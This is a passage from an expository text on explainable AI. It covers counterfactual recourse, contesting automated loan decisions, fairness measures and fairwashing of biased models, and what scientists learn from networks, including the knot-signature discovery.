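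A second problem is that changing one feature often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short at $200,000. The counterfactual is a salary of $100,000 with the same balance. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000, so the lender would have asked for a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 was enough.

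The advice can also fail completely. A farming team might move its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude, but the lower temperature there could cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features influence no others. They propose searching for the easiest action that works, using a causal model of how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to laypeople.

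Finally, the lender may retrain its model before the applicant comes back. Earlier studies found that advice can stop working when the data change, or even when developers retrain a model on the same data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can also make advice stop working by following it. In its example, a company screening applicants for software jobs has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A degree teaches people to program, but GitHub activity is only a sign that they can, and software can fake it by posting small changes every day. If many rejected applicants do this, the activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model gives it no weight.

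The researchers tested this with real data on college students, using a model that predicted first-year grades. After retraining, acceptance fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed counterfactual advice, but it did not fall among people whose advice aimed to improve their actual qualifications. They had deliberately made a sign of ability easier to change than a cause of it, so the drop shows how badly counterfactual advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

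Even advice to change a real cause can fail. In one constructed example, a model accepts people with degrees because 55% of them are qualified. The people it rejects are less self-reliant, and only 18% of them would be qualified after getting a degree. Once rejected people who then got degrees make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

Wachter and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and suggested that an organisation could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the counterfactual's terms within a set period. This would protect applicants, but the organisation would bear the cost of any advice that changed people's scores without making them better risks. The promise would be much safer for the organisation if it advised only changes that improve real qualifications, as König and colleagues recommend.

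### What counts as a wrong decision

Before someone can contest a decision, they need to know what would make it wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and it accepts some risk of misjudging them. This gives two standards:

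- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the truth, so that the bank approves someone who would repay and refuses someone who would not.
- A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the person's features support. The bank sets a threshold τ and should approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x will repay.

The bank knows neither the truth nor p(x), so it approves the application if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is the set of features in its records. The decision can be wrong because the estimate or the records are bad.

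Suppose 100 people have identical features, 70 of them would repay, and the bank lends only to people with a probability of repaying above 80%. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, because each has an estimated 70% chance of repaying, but it is normatively wrong for the 70 who would repay. Someone who thinks the 80% threshold is too strict is making an ethical objection to the bank's standards, a kind of objection that Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside.

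They distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision about this person does not match the truth | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic | This person's true features support the other decision | Incorrect feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
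| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is wrong for someone similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the first two are grounds for overturning a decision. Most models make some mistakes, so a mistake about a similar person is weak evidence of a mistake about this person.

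### Why an odd explanation is not enough

The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas argued that explanations help people contest decisions when combined with intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues found a case in German credit data where their model refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make approval more likely, so the model is clearly wrong somewhere, but the error may be in approving the larger loan rather than in refusing the smaller one.

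The team had deliberately let this model, a decision tree, overfit its training data. It was 68% accurate, slightly worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. A competent lender's model should produce fewer such oddities.

A simpler artificial example shows why an odd explanation proves little, even when the intuition is correct. Each person has one feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment. With an approval threshold of 0.5, the bank should approve people with x above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the bank approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

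- Counterfactual: the model refuses someone at 0.2 but would approve them at 0.26. Two such similar people should get the same decision, so one of the decisions is wrong. The wrong one is the approval at 0.26.
- LIME: for someone at 0.6, the weight on x is −2, although a higher x should help. The model's estimate of 0.8 is indeed wrong, but approving this person is right, and so is approving everyone within 0.1 of them.
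- Anchor: the model approves someone at 0.55, and "x between 0.25 and 0.75" always leads to approval. This conflicts with the sound rule that an x below 0.5 is enough for a refusal. The model is wrong between 0.25 and 0.5, but not at 0.55.

The anchor case is less convincing than the other two because the rule doesn't cover the person at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover someone and the bank decided the other way, its decision would be wrong. But the person could show this from the rule and the decision alone, so the anchor still wouldn't add anything.

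### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. The first is predictive multiplicity, which means that several models with the same overall accuracy give the same person different outcomes. This can happen because developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a network, such as its random starting weights.

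Suppose the bank trains 100 such networks, and 65 refuse our applicant while 35 approve her. If approval is correct, 65 networks are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. Either way, a network picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

This argument assumes that the bank's network is effectively a random pick, so it weakens if the bank has a good reason to prefer that network. It also assumes that the applicant's recorded features are correct and that nobody chose the 100 networks with her in mind.

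Even if all this holds, the smaller share cannot exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a refusal was probably wrong. All 100 networks may also have learned the same mistake from the same data, so their agreement doesn't prove that the refusal was right. Predictive multiplicity is therefore a better reason to review a decision carefully than to reverse it automatically.

### When the record is wrong

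The second kind of evidence is an incorrect feature value. If the applicant can prove her true values, and the model would have approved her on those values, the refusal is epistemically wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model is correct, but this only has to hold for her true values. A bank that rejected this assumption would be questioning the model it relies on.

Suppose someone at the bank entered our applicant's repayment record as 0.5 when it is really 0.9. With the correct value, the network gives

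f(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2

which is just enough for approval. The nearest counterfactual was (0.5, 0.7), so the bank might advise her to improve both her income and her repayment record. She could then spend years raising an income that was already high enough. The gradient, the SHAP values and the anchor are no better. They all describe correctly how the network treats the input (0.3, 0.5), but the network has no access to the true figure, so no explanation of the network can show that the input is wrong.

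A counterfactual could still help her discover the mistake, as Wachter and colleagues intended. If the bank told her that a repayment record of 0.9 would have been enough, and she knew hers was 0.9, she would realise something was wrong. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that an income of 0.7 would have been enough, which would give her no reason to suspect a mistake. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to confirm the data it holds about them.

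### When the model missed something important

The third kind of evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, is a fact that the model did not consider and that would change the decision. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. The accusation may have been reasonable given the submitted answers alone, but not once the teacher has seen the drafts.

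Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem about two ideal models that know the true probabilities, one of which uses additional features. They argue that, on average, the model with more features makes no more normatively wrong decisions than the other. Their proof works for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank requires a repayment probability above 80%, and 200 similar applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and makes 30 wrong decisions. New evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 75% chance and 100 with a 95% chance. The bank now refuses the first group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 5 of whom will default, so it makes 80 wrong decisions.

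More evidence still serves the bank's aims, even though it can mean more wrong refusals. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer. If turning away a good customer counts as one unit, the extra evidence cuts the total cost of the bank's mistakes from 120 to 95.

The theorem assumes that the bank sees the extra evidence about everyone, but real applicants will submit only what helps them. Banks also rarely have a second model that can handle whatever evidence an applicant brings, so the applicant has to argue that the new fact makes repayment much more likely, and the outcome depends on negotiation. Contesting a decision also cannot correct some errors, such as the refusal of someone who will repay only because they later win the lottery.

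### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Huang and Grote demand less from an explanation than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They count a decision as contestable if the person has evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, the person who could have got a loan by asking for 38 more has a good case, because a human should review the file when a result is that odd.

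Even so, they are pessimistic about counterfactuals in their usual form. Any decision has many true counterfactuals, and the organisation chooses which one to give. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected candidate that a PhD would have got them the job, and leave out that a different race would have too. The omission could be deliberate, but even an honest employer may not know which counterfactual a particular person needs.

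People also need other knowledge to use a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him. But he would still have had to show that his illness caused the poor result and, using reports he had from earlier jobs, that it didn't affect his work.

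In an invented case, a model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual explanation tells him that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat or other animal products. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. If the prediction didn't account for this diagnosis, the diagnosis is overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense. The counterfactual can lead Yaojun to bring up his thalassemia if he knows enough medicine to see the connection, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

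Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm, for example, could have asked about his personality test and then about his race. Huang and Grote would also give people a model card, a short document describing the model, and add a list of the features that matter most on average. Caseworkers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge would help people decide what to ask and how to use the answers. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a model on other inputs, and argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to this.

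The organisation has to limit the number of questions because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Caseworkers cost money, and well-off applicants may be better placed to use what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. The organisation would also have to keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the decision, as Wachter and colleagues noted when they proposed a similar service in 2017.

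Leonelli (2026) proposes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* to avoid after-the-fact questioning by having a language model pass its interpretation of a case to a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of how facts affect probabilities. The network would do the reasoning, and people could challenge a particular step in it. This is only a design, and the problem of translating ordinary language into the network's variables is unsolved.

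Our applicant would need to ask only one question. If she entered her true values, (0.3, 0.9), the network would approve her. Since the bank refused her, she would know that its record was wrong, even if it had never shown her the 0.5.

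## Fairness, and what explanations show about it

An applicant who checks her own file cannot tell whether the bank refuses too many people of her race or sex, because that depends on its decisions about many other people. Organisations often expect explanations to help with this too. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness.

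Fairness can mean at least four things here:

- Fair outcomes: groups get comparable results, such as similar approval rates.
- Fair procedure: the bank decides in an acceptable way, for example by using accurate and relevant information, treating people consistently and correcting its mistakes.
- Perceived fairness: people feel that the bank treated them fairly.
- Equally good explanations: the bank's explanations are as accurate and useful for one group as for another.

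A bank can achieve one of these without the others. For example, if it chose borrowers by lottery, it would approve every group at about the same rate while ignoring everyone's repayment record.

### A model that never sees the group

Suppose a bank's model uses only postcode, approving everyone in postcode 1 and refusing everyone in postcode 2. If 80% of applicants from group A and 20% of applicants from group B live in postcode 1, the model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

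An auditor adds group membership to the list of inputs, although the model doesn't use it, and calculates SHAP values by varying each input independently of the other. Switching the group never changes the output, so v(S ∪ {group}) − v(S) = 0 for every set S, and the SHAP value of group membership is exactly zero for every applicant. For someone in postcode 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so postcode gets the whole difference of 0.5. A counterfactual test gives the same impression, since changing the applicant's group while keeping the postcode never changes the decision.

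The zero for group membership is correct because the model doesn't use that feature, but the two groups may still get different outcomes. Postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries much of the same information as the protected one.

Lundberg and Lee's original definition of v(S), the expected output given the known features, produces different attributions. Learning that an applicant belongs to group A raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. For a group A applicant in postcode 1, group membership then gets 0.15 and postcode 0.35. The value for group membership may indicate the proxy, but it also credits a feature that the model never uses.

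Neither calculation shows whether the gap in approvals is unfair. Suppose that, in both groups, 90% of people in postcode 1 and 60% of people in postcode 2 would repay a loan. Three common measures of fair outcomes then disagree:

| Measure | What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | 80% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | 86% | 27% |
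| Predictive parity | Share who repay among those approved | 90% | 90% |

The bank could point to the last row and call its model fair. The conflict extends beyond this example. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that several standard fairness measures cannot all hold at once when groups differ in how often they repay. Someone has to decide which measure matters most, however well the model is explained.

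A large attribution to a protected feature doesn't prove that a model is unfair either. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, give the example of college admission tests, which some students can afford to prepare for and retake. Suppose this adds 10 points to group A's scores without making its members better students. A model that ignored group membership would then favour group A. A model that added 10 points to group B's scores would treat equally able students alike, even though SHAP would show that it uses group membership.

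### What researchers claim

Deck and colleagues collected claims about explanations and fairness from 175 articles and sorted them into seven types. Their objections to these claims draw on other researchers' theorems and experiments.

| Claim | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Explanations make AI fair, in some general sense | A fully transparent model can be unfair, and approval rates can reveal unfair outcomes without any explanation |
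| They let people report on unfairness | A low share for race or sex doesn't guarantee equal outcomes |
| They show where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on assumptions about what is fair and how features affect each other |
| They help people remove unfairness | Dropping a protected feature leaves its proxies in place and can make outcomes worse |
| They help people judge fairness | Misleading explanations can hide unfairness |
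| They make AI seem fairer | People may fail to recognise that a system treats them unfairly |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | There is little evidence that people override the right recommendations |

The fourth objection goes further than the postcode example. Hateful language differs according to the group it targets, so a detector that uses the target group as a feature can be more accurate and fairer. A developer who saw in a SHAP chart that this feature contributed heavily to the predictions, and removed it, would make the detector worse.

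In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi and Drobina (2021) assessed prominent explanation tools and found that many lacked features that could be critical for detecting bias.

### Whether people notice unfair decisions

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment in which 160 online workers judged models that used real data from Broward County to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Half the participants judged a model that was trained on the raw data and counted being African American against a defendant. The others judged a model trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce this bias. Each participant saw six predictions with one of four kinds of explanation and rated how fair each prediction was.

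On average, participants rated the raw model as less fair than the altered one. They gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant had been of another race. Explanations of individual cases exposed these predictions better than descriptions of the whole model did. The most effective kind stated that a different race would have changed the prediction, but it lowered ratings only among people who already thought that using race was unfair. The third of participants who considered using race fair or were neutral did not rate the raw model as less fair than the altered one.

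An explanation that names race makes the problem easy to see. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens with a proxy. Participants predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each borrower's gender, while others saw a proxy for it, the borrower's university, which could be a women's college. They all judged ten borrowers, received information about the model's bias, and then judged ten more.

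Explanations helped participants notice a loan model's bias against women when the model used gender, but not when it used university as a proxy for gender. In both cases, the explanations made participants more likely to accept the biased predictions, so their decisions became less fair. Participants in the proxy case were then told that the model favoured men and which universities had mostly female students. After that, they recognised the unfairness more often and predicted repayment for more women. This information came from data on many people, and an attribution for a single borrower does not contain it.

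### Overriding more, but no more accurately

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and say whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight. Twelve of its 14 recommendations matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers.

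One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw LIME highlight words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw it highlight words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two different models, but the researchers had chosen biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups received identical recommendations.

Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% when explanations showed job-related words and 58.0% when they showed gendered words, and the differences were not significant. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study, people who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, but were no better at picking out its mistakes.

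Their decisions did become more equal in one respect. Without explanations, participants wrongly classed 41% of the female professors as teachers, compared with 22% of the male professors. Explanations showing gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to 10, while those showing job-related words widened it. People who saw gendered words were more likely to call women professors, even when the women were teachers, and to call men teachers. They made about as many errors as people who saw no explanations, but the errors were spread more evenly between the sexes.

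People also rated the AI as fairer when they saw job-related words highlighted (3.53 on a five-point scale) than when they saw gendered words highlighted (2.54), although its recommendations were the same. People who gave the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. A provider could therefore make people follow biased advice more often by highlighting job-related words instead of gendered ones.

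### A recent test with parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more encouraging result. They explained bias with a chart that showed which racial group the model disadvantaged, by how much and through which features. Forty-eight people made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart, in varying order. The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between racial groups.

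| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap between sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |

The gaps shrink steadily, but the number of decisions also doubles at each step, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who works alone judges only four candidates of each race, so an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time might get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The reported gaps are no larger than the average gaps such a person would show, which are about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32.

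Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not distort their results. The close match with chance is still a strong reason for doubt, and repeating the study with equal numbers would resolve it. They also simulated the advice and the charts, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a real model's bias.

### Feeling fairly treated

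People who receive decisions may want different things than the people who make them. In a loan experiment with 267 participants, *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* found that explanations made people feel better informed, while a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

Deck and colleagues review studies in which the result affected people's judgments of fairness more than the explanation did. People tended to call a refusal unfair however the system explained it. In another study, explanations raised ratings of fairness even when the researchers had described the model as unfair. Deck and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for appropriate perceptions, where people consider a system fair only if it is.

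### Cues that nobody suspects

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on postcode can check, but a misleading cue that nobody has thought of is harder to find. For example, one network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. If hospitals with different scanners serve different communities, scanner type can also become a proxy for race or income.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in training images so that they knew what a correct explanation should reveal. In one task, a network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying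 on a cue only if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to the associated class.

When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, heatmaps highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for networks that ignored it. The team scored how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For dog photographs, gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 on the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 on the one that didn't. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

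Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for a classifier that relied on a planted cue:

| Explanation | People not warned about cues | People warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
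| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV, which tests a concept chosen by the user, rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations were still of some use to the others. People who saw heatmaps without a warning gave a sound classifier a 4 and the faulty one a 3, so they had some doubts. But a 3 is a neutral answer, which would not keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital.

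Later in 2022, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* argued that some explanation methods may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposed a way to compare all types of method on this task. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it. This is probably easier in text. Ribeiro and colleagues could see at once that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, whereas a heatmap over a blurred background looks like one over any other background.

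### Making a biased model look fair

Researchers call it fairwashing when a provider uses explanations to make a biased model look fair. Deck and colleagues describe several ways to do it:

- Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike any real applicant. A system can apply a biased rule to real applications and a harmless rule to the artificial ones, so that the explanation describes the harmless rule.
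- Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a provider can search for a readable surrogate that imitates the biased model well enough but seems to follow fair rules.
- Dimanov and colleagues adjusted a model until its protected feature received a low attribution. Its outcomes could become even more unfair, because other features carried the same information.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is deceptive. A provider may also be able to mislead people without lying, since it can often choose the most flattering of several honest explanations.

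Counting the system's actual decisions by group is the most robust check, because none of these tricks hides what happens to real applicants. This requires the provider to keep records that an auditor can trust. An auditor can also submit realistic applications through the normal channel, where the system will find it hard to distinguish them from real ones. An auditor who is given a surrogate model should compare its predictions with the system's real decisions separately for each group. Access to the system's own model also helps, particularly if that model is readable, like Rudin's rule list.

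Popoola and Sheppard go further, arguing that post-hoc methods can never certify that a procedure is fair without assumptions about causes. The postcode example supports their argument. SHAP correctly identifies postcode as the only feature that matters, but whether the bank may fairly use it depends partly on why the two groups live in different places, and the model contains no information about that.

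### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation method that isn't designed to mislead can still serve some people worse than others. Deck and colleagues cite two studies that found differences between groups in fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches the model's outputs. An average can hide such a difference. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B, and a surrogate agrees with the network on 98% of group A but only 68% of group B. Its overall agreement is 95%, yet almost a third of group B would get an explanation that predicts a different decision from the one the network made.

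Equally accurate advice can also burden one group more than another. The postcode bank could truthfully tell every refused applicant to move to postcode 1. Following this advice would require 800 people in group B and 200 in group A to move.

Popoola and Sheppard propose a general condition for fair explanations:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

Among people with the same task-relevant features X_rel, the distribution of explanations E(X) should be the same in every protected group A. For example, a model might approve two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but penalise one more heavily for debt and reward the other more generously for income. This violates the condition, but approval rates alone would not reveal it.

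Whether the postcode bank meets the condition depends on whether postcode counts as relevant. If it does, the bank passes when SHAP varies the inputs independently, because everyone in postcode 1 gets the same explanation. If it doesn't, the bank fails, because members of group A are much more likely to get the explanation for an approval. Popoola and Sheppard add that groups should be equally able to understand and act on explanations, and they say no existing measure captures this.

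### Using explanations to direct an audit

Explanations may still help auditors decide where to look. Suppose an auditor finds that a bank's model, which has 100 inputs, approves 80% of applicants in one group and 20% in another. These rates don't show which inputs produce the gap. If SHAP gives postcode by far the largest attribution, the auditor can check how postcode differs between the groups and whether it predicts repayment better than information that differs less between them. The bank can then retrain the model without postcode and count approvals and defaults again. If the gap remains, other inputs probably carry the same information.

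This gives explanations a modest role that fits the evidence. A misleading SHAP chart might waste the auditor's time, but it could not remove the gap from the count. This role is also consistent with the view of Ras and colleagues (2018) that explanations may help people spot bias in a dataset but cannot resolve it.

To compare approval rates between groups, the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and some organisations don't record this. The auditor also needs enough decisions. With four people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 25 points, but with 1,000 in each and an approval rate of 50%, the typical chance gap is about 2 points.

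An explanation can provide direct evidence in one situation, when it shows that changing only an applicant's recorded race changes the decision. A single such case proves that the model uses race. Dodge and colleagues found 23 of these cases in their data. In all of them the model's confidence was split almost evenly between the two answers, so an auditor who looked only at clear-cut cases would have missed them.

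## Scientific understanding from trained networks

Auditors and refused applicants want to know about the model itself, because the bank acts on its output. Scientists who train a network to predict a disease or the behaviour of a molecule often hope that explaining the network will teach them about the disease or the molecule. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 20 named understanding patterns in data as a goal, the same number that named increasing trust.

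### Explaining the model or the phenomenon

Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use counterfactuals to show the difference between learning about a model and learning about the world. If a bank's model would give a customer a better credit score at a higher income, then a higher income will improve the score, because the model sets it. But if a medical model would predict a lower risk of diabetes at a lower weight, losing weight may not reduce the patient's actual risk, because the model could be wrong about diabetes.

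The argument that explaining a network yields scientific understanding has four premises:

1. The network predicts the phenomenon accurately.
2. It does so because it has learned real structure in the phenomenon.
3. The explanation correctly describes what the network has learned.
4. A scientist can grasp the explanation and use it.

"Understanding" is vague, so it helps to ask what scientists can do afterwards. If they understand a phenomenon better, they can predict new kinds of cases, intervene to change the outcome, or teach others to do so. If they can do none of these after studying a heatmap, they have learned at most something about the network.

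The second premise links the model to the world, and it can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a glucose test mainly for patients they already suspect of developing diabetes. Of the tested patients, 40% later develop it, compared with 5% of the others. A network learns to rely on the test order, and SHAP correctly gives that feature a large share of the prediction. A scientist can use the test order to predict diabetes at this hospital, but cancelling the tests would prevent no illness, and the feature would be useless at a hospital that tests everyone.

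### How much the link matters

The philosopher Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is a weak link between the network and the world, not the network's complexity. She calls a lack of evidence for this link "link uncertainty".

Her first example is a model simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coin to represent two groups of people, and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can be in the minority without being moved. Anyone can understand this model completely, but by itself it gives only a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way segregation could arise. To learn whether real cities became segregated this way, researchers needed evidence about why people move. They gathered some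 only years later, and it gave the model limited support.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are equally hard to interpret. The first distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so a new visual pattern in the network would be worth investigating. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 medical problems, but much less is known about how entries in a record relate to later illness. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and there is little evidence that facial structure reveals the origins of orientation. Sullivan attributes the difference in what scientists can learn from these networks to how well evidence links each one to the phenomenon it predicts.

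The comparison shows that the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless. Zednik and Boelsen consider link uncertainty a kind of opacity, because it comes from not knowing the reasons for a model's predictions. For example, to find out whether Deep Patient tracks illness or doctors' habits, researchers have to learn which inputs it relies on, and SHAP can help them do so. In later work, Sullivan writes that the higher-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details, a position fairly close to Zednik and Boelsen's. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) proposes treating networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities but aren't meant to represent the mechanism behind them.

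Other critics accept that networks can suggest possible causes and new lines of research, but consider this a weak form of understanding. They have a point, since a possible cause may not be the actual one, but a good suggestion is still valuable to someone who can test it. Zednik and Boelsen note that being overweight is a well-confirmed cause of type 2 diabetes, yet many overweight people never develop the disease. They imagine a model whose counterfactuals combine weight loss with the absence of sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Researchers might then suspect that excess weight causes diabetes only together with apnoea, and would need experiments to find out. *Put it to the Test* similarly argues that the output of explanation methods can produce genuine scientific understanding when suitably embedded in research.

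### From a list of measurements to a theorem

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same no matter how you bend the loop. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and mathematicians knew of few connections between the two. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that a knot's geometry might predict its signature, a whole-number invariant from algebra.

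They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots in a test set, compared with 25% by chance, so some relationship probably existed. To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's error and xᵢ is one measurement. This is the gradient from the loan example, applied to the error and averaged over a whole dataset, which makes it a global explanation. Three numbers stood out. They describe two distances, the longitudinal translation λ and the meridional translation μ, which is a complex number a + bi and so counts as two measurements. A second network that received only λ, a and b did as well as the first.

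The mathematicians then thought about what these numbers mean geometrically and combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

The signature was roughly half the slope. For example, if λ is 16 and a and b are both 1, the slope is 8 and the signature should be about 4. A straight-line model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time, so the slope was enough to match the network's accuracy. People worked out the formula themselves, after using the gradients to pick three quantities from a list.

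Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is never more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Several large datasets agreed with this. The team then built about 36,000 unusual knots specifically to test the conjecture, and some of them broke it. For the revised version, they returned to the attribution results and brought in another of the measurements with high scores, the injectivity radius. They proved that

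|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot, the large family of knots they were studying. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would stand even if the gradients had misdescribed what the network was doing.

*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) argues that the network's part in this was small. The mathematicians had already chosen about twelve promising measurements, only three of them mattered, and the relationship was simple, so conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Davis also objects to the claim that the network guided anyone's intuition, because no teacher would try to build students' intuition by reporting that a pattern usually holds and depends mostly on features A, B and C. Both objections seem right, but they concern how much credit the network deserves, and the mathematicians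 still ended up with a relationship they can use and teach.

Davis thinks the network played a much larger role in the team's second result, which concerns pairs of permutations (ways of reordering a list). Each pair has a short polynomial and a graph, which can contain 362,880 nodes for a list of nine items. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the graph alone determines the polynomial, but the graphs are too large for people to spot a pattern.

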